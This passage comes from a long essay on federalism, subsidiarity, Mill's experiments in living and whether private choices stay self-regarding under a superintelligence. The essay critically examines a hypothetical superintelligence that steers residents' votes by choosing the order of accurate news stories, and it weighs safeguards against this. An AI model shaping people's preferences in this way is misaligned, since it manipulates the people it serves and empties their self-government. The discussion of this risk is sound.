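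Suppose the valley and the next town both spray against mosquitoes. After g weeks of spraying, another week is worth (4 − g) thousand dollars to the valley and (8 − g) thousand dollars to the town. A week costs $2,000 in either place. Each sprays until another week would be worth only what it costs, so the valley chooses 2 weeks and the town chooses 6.

But mosquitoes fly, so suppose that each week of spraying in one place also gives the other a benefit of k. The best amounts are now 2 + k and 6 + k. Neither district counts the other's benefit, so they still choose 2 and 6, and each stops k weeks short. At the point where a district stops, more spraying would be worth k more than it costs, and this surplus shrinks steadily to zero over the missing weeks. The loss from each district's choice is therefore the area of a triangle, k²/2, and the total loss is

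k²/2 + k²/2 = k²

A central government that had to set one level for both would do best with 4 + k weeks. The valley would then spray for 2 weeks too many and the town for 2 weeks too few. Each error causes a loss of 2²/2 = 2, so the total loss is 4, whatever k is.

| Benefit to the other district (k) | Loss from local choice | Loss from the best uniform level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
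| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |

Local choice is better when k is below 2. More generally, if the districts' own choices differ by d weeks, the uniform level loses d²/4, so local choice is better when k is less than half of d. The more people's tastes differ, the larger the spillovers must be to justify a uniform rule. The two districts might also avoid the loss by negotiating, as the neighbours did over the workshop.

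*Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* finds that larger spillovers can increase the advantage of local over central choice if local governments spend more on public services than a central government would. This is because each district benefits more from what the others spend.

### A centre that can tailor its policy

Oates's result depends on the centre imposing the same level everywhere. A centre that sprayed for 2 + k weeks in the valley and 6 + k in the town would lose nothing, so it would do better than local choice whenever k was above zero. Oates thought a distant government was unlikely to know enough about local tastes and costs to do this. A superintelligence could know more about both than the valley's own council, which would remove the efficiency case for local choice.

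The argument from self-government still applies. If k is zero, a superintelligence that sprayed for exactly 2 weeks without asking would give the residents what they would have chosen, but it would still fail to respect them, like the colleague who swaps one hummus wrap for another. When k is above zero, deciding separately costs money. With k at 1, it costs each district $500 a summer, which the residents might gladly pay. With k at 10, it costs each district $50,000, and the valley's choice affects the town so much that the valley's residents can hardly call it their own affair.

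In 2003, the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate dropped the assumption of uniformity. In their model, a central legislature of district representatives can spend a different amount on each district and pays for everything from a common tax. They found that the case for local choice still holds because of how such legislatures behave. If a bare majority takes control, it spends on its own districts and neglects the rest. If the representatives cooperate, voters elect people who want more spending than they do, because other districts will share the cost.

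In the mosquito example, suppose k is zero and the two districts split all costs equally. Each week of spraying in the valley then costs the valley 1 instead of 2, so it wants 3 weeks instead of 2. The town likewise wants 7 instead of 6. Both end up spraying for an extra week that isn't worth its cost. Besley and Coate found that large spillovers reduce such conflicts between districts, because people then also care about services elsewhere. When districts have identical tastes, a uniform centre does at least as well as local choice in Oates's model, but in Besley and Coate's model local choice is better if spillovers are small.

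A superintelligence wouldn't need a legislature, but whoever instructed it could use tailored policies to exploit people. Besley and Coate point out that if a central government could tax each district differently, the district in power could take everything from the other. They suspect that this is why federations usually tax everyone under the same rules. Uniform rules are wasteful, but they are hard to use against one community. The valley's residents might reasonably prefer a clumsy rule that also applied to eight billion outsiders over a perfectly tailored rule that applied only to them.

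### Moving to another district

A resident who wants 6 weeks of spraying could move to the town. In 1956, the economist Charles Tiebout argued that people reveal which public services they want by choosing where to live. If there are enough communities with different mixes of services and taxes, everyone can find one that suits them. Brueckner describes this outcome as market-like, but contrasts it with research on tax competition, a bad side of decentralization. When communities tax businesses that can leave, each keeps its rate low to avoid losing them, and all may end up with poorer services than their residents want.

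Boadway and Tremblay note that Tiebout's result also requires the number of communities to adjust until each has the best population size, and that real households are far from perfectly mobile. A superintelligence could make it cheap to move and to found new communities, and people who no longer needed jobs could live anywhere. But many residents would still be tied to the valley by family, language or faith. Moving also doesn't stop spillovers, and a household that leaves the town to escape the valley's smoke still loses its home.

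### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the rule that a decision belongs to the smallest unit able to deal with it adequately, which may be a family or a trade association as well as a local government. Its best-known early statement is in *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pope Pius XI's 1931 encyclical, in which he called it a grave wrong for a larger association to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. The word comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help, because larger bodies exist to help smaller ones, not to absorb them.

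The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 brought the principle into EU law. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union now sets two conditions for EU action, except in areas such as tariffs where only the EU may act. The member states must be unable to achieve the aim sufficiently themselves, whether nationally, regionally or locally. The EU must also be able to achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action.

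National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft EU law by sending a "reasoned opinion". Each country has two votes, for a total of 54. Objections that reach a third of the votes, or a quarter for laws on policing and criminal justice, trigger a "yellow card". The European Commission must then review its proposal, but it may keep it. For most laws, objections that reach a majority of the votes trigger an "orange card". If the Commission still keeps its proposal, either the European Parliament or the member states' governments can reject it for breaching subsidiarity.

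This procedure has seldom stopped a law. The European Parliament (2025) counted 577 subsidiarity checks and reasoned opinions, but only three yellow cards and no orange card. After the first yellow card, in 2012, the Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike, though it denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity. It kept the proposals that drew the other two cards, on a European public prosecutor and on workers posted abroad, and both became law. According to the European Commission's *Annual report 2022 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2023), no proposal in 2022 drew more than five reasoned opinions. Five opinions carry at most ten votes, and a yellow card usually needs 18.

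A conference of parliamentary committees recommended a lower threshold in 2024. Agence Europe's *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that the Commission opposed the change and said it would require amending the treaties. The principle may have an effect despite the small number of cards, since the Commission may drop or soften proposals before publishing them. But the valley's residents could not rely on a procedure that lets the larger body keep its proposal after hearing the objections.

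The wording of the test would also matter to the residents. A superintelligence could achieve almost any aim better than they could, so a rule that gave each decision to whoever could handle it best would leave them almost nothing to decide. The word "adequately" protects them, because spraying for 2 weeks when 2.1 would be ideal is still adequate. It also matters who states the aim. If the aim is the same standard everywhere, no valley can achieve it alone, so the decision always goes to the centre.

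### Who counts as affected

Matching decisions to the people they affect has a democratic version, the all-affected principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that it leads to giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. His argument runs roughly as follows:

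1. Whom a vote affects depends on its result. If the valley votes to dam its river, farmers downstream lose their water, but if it votes against the dam, they lose nothing.
2. We have to know who may vote before we know the result, so we must include everyone whom any possible result would affect.
3. The options on the ballot also depend on who takes part. So we must include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.
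4. That includes just about everyone in the world.

In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin accepts that everyone would ideally vote on everything, but says this may be unworkable or even undesirable in the world as it is. The political scientist Robert Dahl had noticed in 1970 that the principle might lead in this direction. In an essay in Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), Goodin recalls Dahl's story of a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections.

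Including too many people in a vote can change the result. Goodin thinks it does no harm, because those with no interest at stake will vote at random and make no difference, but random votes rarely cancel exactly. If 8 billion outsiders voted on the valley's affairs by tossing coins, one side would typically lead by about 70,000 votes, ten times the valley's 7,000 adults. Even if the valley were unanimous, it would lose about 47% of the time. And not all the outsiders would vote at random, since the devout woman would vote against pork.

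Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting each person's vote by how much a decision affects her. People with nothing at stake would have no influence. But if mild distress counts as an effect, eight billion tiny votes against pork could outweigh the residents' votes. Weighting therefore protects the valley only if somebody has already decided that distress at other people's meals doesn't count.

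Other theorists would give a vote only to those who have to obey the decision. This rule would probably keep most outsiders out of the valley's votes, though Goodin argues that it too would extend the right to vote far beyond today's voters. It would also give people in the next town no say over the smoke they breathe, because they don't live under the valley's laws.

*Defining the demos* gives the reply that best fits a protected domain. It argues for limiting what a group may do, much as the harm principle limits individuals, instead of enlarging the group that decides. On this view, the town needs a rule against the smoke rather than votes for people in the valley. Goodin also limits what majorities may do, because he thinks any reason for counting votes is also a reason not to let a majority vote for genocide.

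This reply depends on knowing what counts as harm. How far effects reach can help determine who should deal with a harm, but not which effects are harms. Without that distinction, the valley's dinners would be a global matter because outsiders around the world dislike pork.

### Overlapping authorities

Different harms and services reach different groups, so no single set of borders fits them all. Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, concluded that matching governments to benefits would call for different but overlapping jurisdictions. Tiebout's later paper, *Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization*, notes that two communities together might get more than twice the protection against a serious fire, while combining their efforts against mosquitoes may add little. The valley and the town might therefore share a fire brigade but spray separately. Other decisions could go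 to other groups:

| Decision | Whom it mainly affects | Who might decide |
|---|---|---|
| What a resident reads | The resident | The resident |
| How high to build a flood wall | Households along the river | A river board that they elect |
| How many wood stoves to burn | The valley and the next town | A joint smoke authority |
| Whether anyone may breed pathogens | Everyone | A universal code |

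The Dutch already elect water boards separate from their town councils. But a resident who belonged to twenty such bodies could hardly follow them all, and the bodies' decisions would affect one another. If the smoke authority restricted stoves in January, whoever supplied the valley's electricity would have to respond quickly. AI agents could reduce both problems by keeping residents informed and the authorities in touch with each other.

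### What Ostrom found

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had shared resources for centuries without ruining them. Many economists had expected users to ruin such resources unless the state took control or somebody owned them, because each user gains from taking more while everyone bears the damage. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture in summer than he could feed through the winter. Irrigators near Valencia watched one another's use of the canals and took disputes to a weekly court.

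She compared such successes with failures, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka. The lasting systems had clear boundaries, so everyone knew who could use the resource. Most users could help change the rules, and the monitors were either users themselves or answerable to the users. Penalties usually started small and grew with repeated offences. Outside governments accepted the users' right to organize. Larger systems worked in layers, with small groups running their own canals within a wider association. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for these principles.

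Ostrom's main cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, so the valley could probably govern its own forest or river this way. The residents could also use her findings when negotiating over a nightwatchman, to ask for monitors who answer to them and small penalties for small offences. But one of her conditions is that outsiders accept the community's right to make rules, and the residents could not guarantee that themselves. Her cases also don't show that a community can keep that right against a neighbour thousands of times as powerful.

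### Authority in layers

Krier learns from Ostrom that people can often govern themselves from the bottom up, and proposes nesting the authorities over AI agents like Russian dolls. The outermost layer is the law, which forbids agents to help with crimes. Within the law, the companies that provide agents set their own rules, and customers who dislike a company's rules can switch to a competitor. Within those rules, each person adjusts her agent to her own values.

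The middle layer protects customers only if they have somewhere else to go, and the valley's residents might not. The outer layer, the law, overrides the inner layers when they conflict, so the freedom at the core depends on how limited the law is. Krier wants the law to stay basic, but nesting the layers doesn't guarantee that it will.

Catholic subsidiarity starts from the opposite presumption, that the smaller unit decides unless it cannot cope. A designer could combine this presumption with Krier's layers by letting a larger authority overrule a smaller one only on the matter the larger one exists to handle. The river board could then make a household lower its flood wall, but could not control what the family ate or read. Someone would still have to rule on disputed cases.

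## Experiments in living as a benefit to outsiders

People would want to avoid most of the spillovers discussed so far. But a community that lives differently from its neighbours also creates a spillover they should welcome, because they can see how its way of life turns out without having to try it. Outsiders can learn from the mistakes of the valley's residents, which gives them a selfish reason to leave the valley alone, though a weaker one than it first appears.

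In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill tells readers who don't want much freedom themselves that they "might possibly learn something" from people who use it. Because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, he thinks they benefit from hearing different opinions and seeing different "experiments of living". Few people will ever improve on existing custom, but those few need a society that leaves them free to try. Custom is evidence of what worked for others, but their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or it may not apply to someone with an unusual character. Mill thinks it is no easier to fit a man with a life than with boots, which must be made to his measure or chosen from a whole warehouse, and each experiment gives other people another way of life to choose from.

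Mill credits Europe's progress to the variety of its people, and warns that Europe could stagnate as China had. The comparison is poor evidence, since the Chinese invented printing, gunpowder and paper money during the millennia when he thought they had made no progress. His argument depends on whether people can learn from one another's lives.

### How a life can test an idea of the good

A farmer can judge a new seed by the size of the harvest. It is less obvious how to judge a new idea of what makes life good, because the idea includes its own standard of success. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed a way to do this in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), using Mill's own life as her example.

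James Mill raised his son, John Stuart, on the principles of Bentham, who thought that happiness consists in pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, the boy began Greek at three and political economy at thirteen, and went through a profound crisis between 1826 and 1830. He had asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he worked for came about, and realized that he would not. Bentham's theory offered no remedy. Mill recovered with the help of Romantic writers and came to give feeling and creativity a larger place in happiness. On Anderson's account, a conception of the good passes the test if the person living by it finds it compelling and can use it to explain and resolve her crises. Bentham's conception failed this test for Mill, who had been trained from childhood to believe it.

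Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, notes how personal this test is. The young man may have been miserable because he was overworked, not because he was misled, and what he learned helps only people who are enough like him. He also didn't volunteer for the experiment, which his father ran on him. Schliesser contrasts Anderson's reading with that of the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, who thinks whole groups can experiment over long periods, testing both ideas of a good life and rules for living together.

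Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines experiments on this larger scale. After slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour, and the freed people fought over the terms. A planter might have concluded that free labour had failed because sugar output fell, while a woman who now grew food on her own plot might have called it a success. Anderson argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help to design and interpret them. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, adds that if a society changed its norms by learning in this way, we have reason to call the change progress without first assuming which norms are right. By this standard, outsiders judging the valley would have to ask the residents how it was going as well as watch it themselves.

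### Who pays and who learns

Suppose a household in the valley considers sharing a kitchen and pooling its money with two other households. It would lose 10 from the quarrels and inconvenience of trying this. The arrangement has a 1% chance of working, and if it works, it would be worth 200 to this household and 200 to each of 40 others that could copy it.

expected gain to the household = 1% × 200 − 10 = −8

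expected gain to everyone = 1% × 200 × 41 − 10 = 72

The household won't try it, although the trial would be well worth it for the valley as a whole. Each of the 40 others would also rather let somebody else go first. Economists call this kind of knowledge a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude anyone. In the mathematical model in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023), people who care too little about the future have no incentive to experiment on their own, and fast communication draws them all to whatever currently works best.

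A subsidy of more than 8 would change the household's mind. But a subsidy achieves nothing if the experiment would happen anyway, and most people who live unusually do so because they believe in it or enjoy it. The valley's residents farm for their own reasons, not to inform anyone, and they need outsiders to stop making their experiment harder. Mill complained that in his day anyone who did "what nobody does" risked being declared insane and losing his property to his relatives.

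Social disapproval also makes experiments in living harder, but outsiders can't pass on what they have learned from a failed experiment without criticizing it. Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, points out that the criticism Mill allowed can enforce conformity if there is enough of it, but also suggests that standing up to it may develop a person's character. To help people learn from the valley, outsiders should be free to publish every fault they find in it, but not to organize a boycott that makes its way of life unaffordable.

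### When knowing less helps a group learn

In the early twentieth century, doctors had two theories about what caused stomach ulcers, excess acid or bacteria. In 1954, a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and nearly everyone abandoned the bacterial theory. The study used a stain that does not show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory decades later and won the Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Each scientist who followed the evidence in 1954 behaved sensibly, but medicine would have done better if fewer of them had heard about the study.

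In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study how this can happen. In one version, up to ten doctors choose between an old drug, which they know works half the time, and a new one. The new drug works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors think the figure might be 49.9%, and each starts with a random degree of confidence in it. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she favours, then revises her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If all the doctors give up the new drug, they stop learning about it and never correct their mistake. Zollman found that groups with more links between doctors agreed sooner but were wrong more often, because an unlucky run of results reached everybody at once. In a sparser network, a few doctors would not hear about those results and would keep trying the better drug.

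*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran these simulations with a wider range of numbers, at least 10,000 times for each setting. It compared groups in which everyone hears from everyone with rings in which each doctor hears from two neighbours. With ten doctors and a new drug that worked 51% of the time, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points. At 52.5% it disappeared. When the drugs were as similar as in Zollman's version but there were 100 doctors, the ring always found the better drug and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the fully connected group took 20. Sparse links helped noticeably only when the options were very similar, the group was small or each round brought little data. Rosenstock and her colleagues also think there are better remedies than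 limiting communication, such as having some people keep testing both options.

Whole ways of life may fall within this narrow range, because the differences between decent lives are often small and each life slowly yields a single result. Billions of people could supply plenty of data about diets, so isolating them from one another's results would only slow their learning. But there might be only a few dozen communities like the valley, and if they all quickly copied whichever looked most successful, they might abandon a better arrangement after one bad decade. The simulations also assume that the same option is best for everyone, which Mill denied.

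Experiments with people give some support to partial separation. In 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had groups play a computer game in which players combined ingredients. The most complex solutions required joining the products of two separate lines of development. Players who could see everyone's results copied the most successful player, so the group pursued one line and never found those solutions. Some partly connected groups of the same size did find them. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes a contest in which 733 programmers tried a much wider range of approaches when they could not communicate. Something similar seems to happen in science. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) reports that when closely linked groups of researchers made claims about how drugs affect genes, later experiments were much less likely to confirm them, because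 the original studies were not independent.

These results favour groups that work apart and then compare notes. A valley that nobody ever heard from would teach outsiders nothing.

### Everyone asking the same adviser

Mill thought that better communication was making people more alike, since they read the same things and went to the same places. AI models could have a stronger effect if billions of people took advice from a few of them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own culture, some with an AI model suggesting how to continue. With the suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each.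 Most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

Both studies measured short pieces of writing, so neither shows that AI makes people's lives more alike. A person who borrows a model's phrases may still live as she pleases. But the studies do show how a shared source of suggestions can reduce variety without anyone intending it. That loss of variety would make a community that didn't use the source more useful to outsiders.

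### What the argument leaves unprotected

The value of knowledge is a reason to protect a way of life only as long as others can learn from it. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill considers the objection that society need not tolerate conduct that people have tried and condemned since the beginning of the world. A farming valley could still teach outsiders something, even though people have farmed for about 10,000 years, because it would be unusual in staying outside idealized rule. Without such a place, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether idealized rule had made their lives better, just as doctors find it hard to judge a drug without untreated patients for comparison. This need for comparison is a good reason to have ten such valleys, but outsiders would learn little more from a thousandth.

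Variety can also last too long. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps researchers' approaches diverse can also delay agreement on one that works, while patients get the worse drug. In a later set of simulations, Zollman found that either limited communication or stubborn beliefs could help a group, but a group with both never agreed on the better option. A devout valley with little outside contact might have both. If circumstances keep changing, however, variety stays useful for longer because an option that is worse now may become the better one.

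A deeper problem is that the argument treats the residents' conduct as affecting other people. If outsiders' gains are the reason to protect an experiment, larger gains could be a reason to force people into one. Volunteers differ from everyone else, so researchers would learn more by assigning residents to ways of life at random. They could also preserve the valley as a comparison group by forbidding its residents to change. Schliesser describes how Robert Owen, an early industrialist, ran the Scottish mill village of New Lanark as an experiment in housing, schooling and discipline. Owen called his principles "universal" and proposed applying them to the whole nation from the top down, though he never shared the data behind them.

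Mill would not allow people to be compelled to take part in experiments in living. He says that an exceptional person can claim only "freedom to point out the way", and that the power to compel others would corrupt him. But this limit comes from Mill's views about liberty, not from the value of knowledge. Residents who decline to take part in an informative experiment fail to benefit outsiders but don't harm them, so the harm principle leaves them free to refuse. Outsiders' interest in learning can therefore be an extra reason to respect a protected domain, but it can't be the basis of the residents' right to one.

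Outsiders may also learn the wrong lesson. A practice's benefits often appear before its harms, and people tend to follow the crowd. In the simulations in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), conformity generally made people less likely to choose well. *Better than Best* finds that groups whose members always copy the best solution they know of can get stuck with a poor one. Bad copying reduces the benefit that outsiders get from the valley, but it doesn't justify suppressing the valley's customs, because adults who adopt a foolish custom after seeing it elsewhere have made their own choice.

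### If a superintelligence could predict the results

A superintelligence might predict how a way of life would turn out before anyone tried it. Outsiders would then have little to learn from watching the valley. Mill partly concedes this, since he calls diversity a good only "until mankind are much more capable than at present" of seeing every side of the truth.

But accurate predictions might require simulating a whole community in detail. If the simulated people could suffer, the simulation would itself be an experiment on people who never agreed to it. Cruder methods might avoid this. Insurers predict how many customers will die each year without simulating anyone, but they rely on records of millions of similar lives, and no such records exist for a new way of life.

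Idealized preferences may also depend on experiences that people get only by living. Mill held that only people who have experienced two pleasures can judge between them. John Dewey went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we test value judgments by acting on them and seeing whether we can accept the results. Suppose a superintelligence correctly predicts that a young woman would prefer farming after ten years on a farm and city life after ten years in a city. Neither prediction settles what she would want if she knew more. The AI could imagine a version of her who had lived both lives, but her preference might depend on which life came first, and the AI might have to simulate someone living through twenty years to find out.

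In such cases, her experience helps to create her preference, not just reveal it. This seems to be the better reply, but it applies only to choices that change people, such as faith, work or home. It doesn't apply to a choice between two stoves, where a superintelligence could probably predict which one she would like.

Outsiders would also want to check the predictions. If a superintelligence claimed to be right 95% of the time and 30 of 100 trials turned out differently than it predicted, outsiders would know something was wrong. But a few hundred volunteers might be enough for this check, which is far less experimenting than Mill hoped for.

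Mill had other reasons for wanting people to choose their own way of life. He thought that people develop judgement and self-control only by using them, and that a person's way of living can be best for him simply because it is his own. Both reasons would still hold if prediction were perfect. But they are about what the residents gain by choosing for themselves, so they would give outsiders no selfish reason to tolerate the valley.

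## Whether any choice stays self-regarding under a superintelligence

Mill's readers could tolerate Stephen's objection that every act affects other people, because nobody could trace most of those effects or do much about them. A superintelligence might be able to trace them and act on them. If even a valley resident's choice to spend the evening at home with a novel turns out to be other people's business, the protected domain is empty.

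Five arguments lead to this conclusion, based on foresight, responsibility, opportunity cost, the formation of preferences, and power. They rely on different premises, so each needs its own answer.

### Foresight

1. An act is other-regarding if it carries a definite risk of damage to others.
2. Most private acts carry some risk to others, and we treat them as private only because we can't tell what the risk is.
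3. A superintelligence could tell.

For example, a superintelligence might calculate that if a builder stays up late reading, she will be tired the next day, and that this will raise the chance that she drops a roof beam on a workmate and kills him by one in ten million.

Knowing about a risk doesn't make it larger. If "definite" means only that somebody has calculated the risk, the protected domain will shrink whenever forecasting improves. A threshold based on how likely and how bad the damage is, like the one we needed for lighting candles, prevents this. Rees's distinction between affecting people and affecting their interests also helps, because many effects a superintelligence could trace, such as a duller conversation at breakfast, damage nobody's interests.

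Small risks still add up. If all 7,000 adults in the valley stayed up late every night, they would cause about one death every four years. LawAI expects AI to make spillovers easier to measure and tax, and points out that most of them are local. If the residents valued preventing a death at $10 million, the reader would owe about $1 a night. But charging her would require tracking her bedtime. Instead, all the residents could pay into a fund for accident victims, which seems fair because they all impose similar risks on one another.

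A threshold doesn't help if the superintelligence foresees a grave harm. Suppose it knows that if the reader leaves home at 8:00 tomorrow, a chain of events will kill a cyclist, and that if she leaves at 8:05, the cyclist will be unharmed. It could warn either of them, and she would almost certainly wait. If she refused, her departure would be other-regarding, like any other act that a person knows will kill someone. Such cases might be rare, because small errors in forecasts, such as weather forecasts, often grow quickly. For most long chains of events, even a superintelligence might know only that an act was as likely to save a stranger as to kill one.

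Designers could also commit the superintelligence not to act on forecasts of small harms from private choices. Doctors make a similar commitment when they keep patients' secrets, even though breaking a confidence would sometimes prevent harm. The superintelligence would let some accidents happen that it could have prevented, but residents could make ordinary decisions without having to defend the consequences.

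### Responsibility

Someone who knowingly lets an event happen when they could easily prevent it has, in a sense, chosen it. A superintelligence could easily prevent almost anything in the valley, so it would in this sense choose whatever it permitted there, and leaving the residents alone would be one way of ruling them.

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) makes a similar argument about ordinary governments. The economist Thomas Nixon Carver thought the state could protect property and enforce contracts while exposing people to very little coercion. Hale replied that protecting property means forcing everyone except the owner to leave it alone, even people who would use it peacefully. Someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is paying the owner to lift that ban. A worker without property may not eat other people's food, farm their land or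 use their machines, so he must work for one of them or starve. Workers can put pressure on owners in turn by threatening to quit. Hale concluded that people's incomes depend on how much pressure each can put on the others, and that governments cannot avoid interfering in the economy.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related point about baselines in 1987. He was writing about *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the United States Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakery employees to 10 hours a day and 60 hours a week, as Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts. Sunstein argued that the judges treated the existing rules of property and contract as part of nature, and so saw the limit on hours as interference but not the rules that determined how badly a baker needed the job. David Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* disputes this account of what the judges believed,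 but Sunstein's point about baselines could be right even if his history is wrong.

The same point applies to the ridge, where the superintelligence has no neutral option. It either uses force to keep outsiders off the valley's land or leaves the residents unprotected against them.

But it doesn't follow that nothing is private, because who is responsible for an act is a separate question from whom it affects. When a competent adult refuses a blood transfusion, a hospital could save his life by strapping him down and giving it anyway. If the hospital lets him refuse, it has to justify that choice, and it can do so by saying the decision was his. A superintelligence could justify letting the reader stay up late in the same way, even if it could easily stop her.

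Hale warned that calling an act coercive doesn't condemn it. According to *Are Markets Coercive?*, progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives both use his argument to condemn capitalism. They need a further argument to show that a particular kind of coercion is wrong, and so does anyone who objects to coercion that protects the valley.

Responsibility for harm to others is a harder question. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) argued that if executions deter enough murders, respect for life may require them. They think the distinction between acts and omissions is misleading here because a government is a special kind of moral agent. Critics disputed the evidence for deterrence, but the reasoning would apply even more strongly to a superintelligence, which could prevent far more harm. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that the argument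 would justify the state in committing any injustice expected to prevent more injustice. By Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning, a superintelligence could then justifiably imprison an innocent resident whenever this would keep two others from being kidnapped.

That is a good reason to keep some distinction between doing wrong and failing to prevent it, even for a very powerful agent. But the argument from responsibility still establishes that a superintelligence could not defend the valley's borders or share of resources just by saying it had left things alone. It would have to show that these arrangements were fair.

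### Opportunity cost

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If digital people could run on the same power, the ten kilowatts we allowed each resident earlier could support 500 of them. Whatever the woman reading her novel uses is unavailable to others, and a superintelligence could nearly always find a better use for it. If losing that better use damages others, her evening of reading is other-regarding.

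The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why many theories of value extend to private choices. An axiology ranks whole worlds by how good they are, including what happens in people's own backyards. If it ranks them by total happiness, a world is worse when a man watches bad television but would get more pleasure from Mozart. Carlsmith calls wishes about what other people do with what is properly theirs "meddling preferences."

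Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips with their own money. Liberals would normally leave them alone. He then supposes that the group is so productive that it fairly acquires most of the future's resources, while everyone else stays safe and very rich by today's standards. He thinks turning nearly everything within reach into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes this from killing people or stealing from them, and compares it to one country reaching uninhabited land before another.

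This distinction answers most of the argument, as it did for the settlers who fill a galaxy with rituals. Whether resources could be put to better use matters when people divide them, but the residents don't harm anyone by keeping a fair share. If they did, everyone who took a day off would harm the people that day's work could have helped.

A tax could meet needs that arise after the division without giving others control over how people live. If an emergency required a tenth of the valley's energy, each resident would still have nine of her ten kilowatts, and nobody would need to ask whether she used them to read novels.

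### Preference formation

The argument about preferences doesn't depend on any effect on other people.

1. People's current preferences deserve special respect because they are their own.
2. A superintelligence that controls what reaches the valley also influences what the residents come to want.
3. If it can predict the result of each influence, then by choosing the influence it chooses the preference.
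4. So when it defers to their preferences, it defers to its own earlier choice.

Suppose the residents will vote on whether to let outsiders mine the metal under the valley. A superintelligence supplies their news, all of it accurate. It predicts that 65% will vote for the mine if they first read about the hospitals the mine would pay for, and 45% if they first read about the dust. One of the stories has to come first, and their order will decide the vote.

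LawAI describes a similar danger in elections that include AI voters. Developers can adjust an AI's preferences much more readily than parents can control their children's detailed political views, so whoever can afford the most computers could create the most votes. A superintelligence might gain comparable control over human voters.

Every preference has causes, and a woman's taste for novels is still her own if her mother read to her. Choosing an influence in order to produce a preference undermines that preference. Designers could therefore forbid the superintelligence from selecting influences based on the preferences they would create. It could toss a coin for each resident to decide which story comes first, and about 55% would then vote for the mine. Or it could let residents choose their own sources, including advisers built by other developers.

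The residents could also test for manipulation by having 500 of them, chosen at random, get their news elsewhere. A difference of 20 percentage points between that group's votes and everyone else's would be hard to miss. But the test would not reveal an influence that had slowly shaped everyone since childhood. Shielding the valley from outside arguments would reduce that influence, but it would leave the residents ignorant, and whoever decided what to keep out would still influence them.

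This is the hardest of the five arguments to answer. It shows that a rule protecting current preferences can protect nothing if the ruler also controls where those preferences come from, though it doesn't show that reading a novel is other people's business. The rule has to protect how people form their wishes as well as how they act on them.

### Power

As technology improves, ordinary people may become able to cause a catastrophe from home, which would give everyone an interest in what happens in every home. As with the nightwatchman, this justifies checking homes for dangerous equipment and materials, but it gives outsiders no interest in which novel the reader picks.

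LawAI also considers the possibility that cheap weapons would give leaders more to fear from ordinary citizens, and so more reason to keep sharing wealth with them. That incentive would offer the valley little protection, because a weapon that could kill everyone in the next town might still be useless against a superintelligence.

Technology can also make choices more private. Going to market endangered other shoppers when anyone with a cough might have had a deadly disease, but it wouldn't if everyone were immune. Filters that removed 99% of the smoke from the valley's stoves would reduce deaths in the next town from the supposed 40 each winter to about two every five winters, if deaths fell in proportion to smoke, and the residents could compensate the victims' families. Soundproofing would let the woman by the river run her workshop all night. Distance would also work, since smoke on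 another planet wouldn't reach anyone here. A superintelligence could enlarge some domains in these ways, but somebody would have to pay for the filters, and people would have to agree to use them.

### When everyone can claim harm

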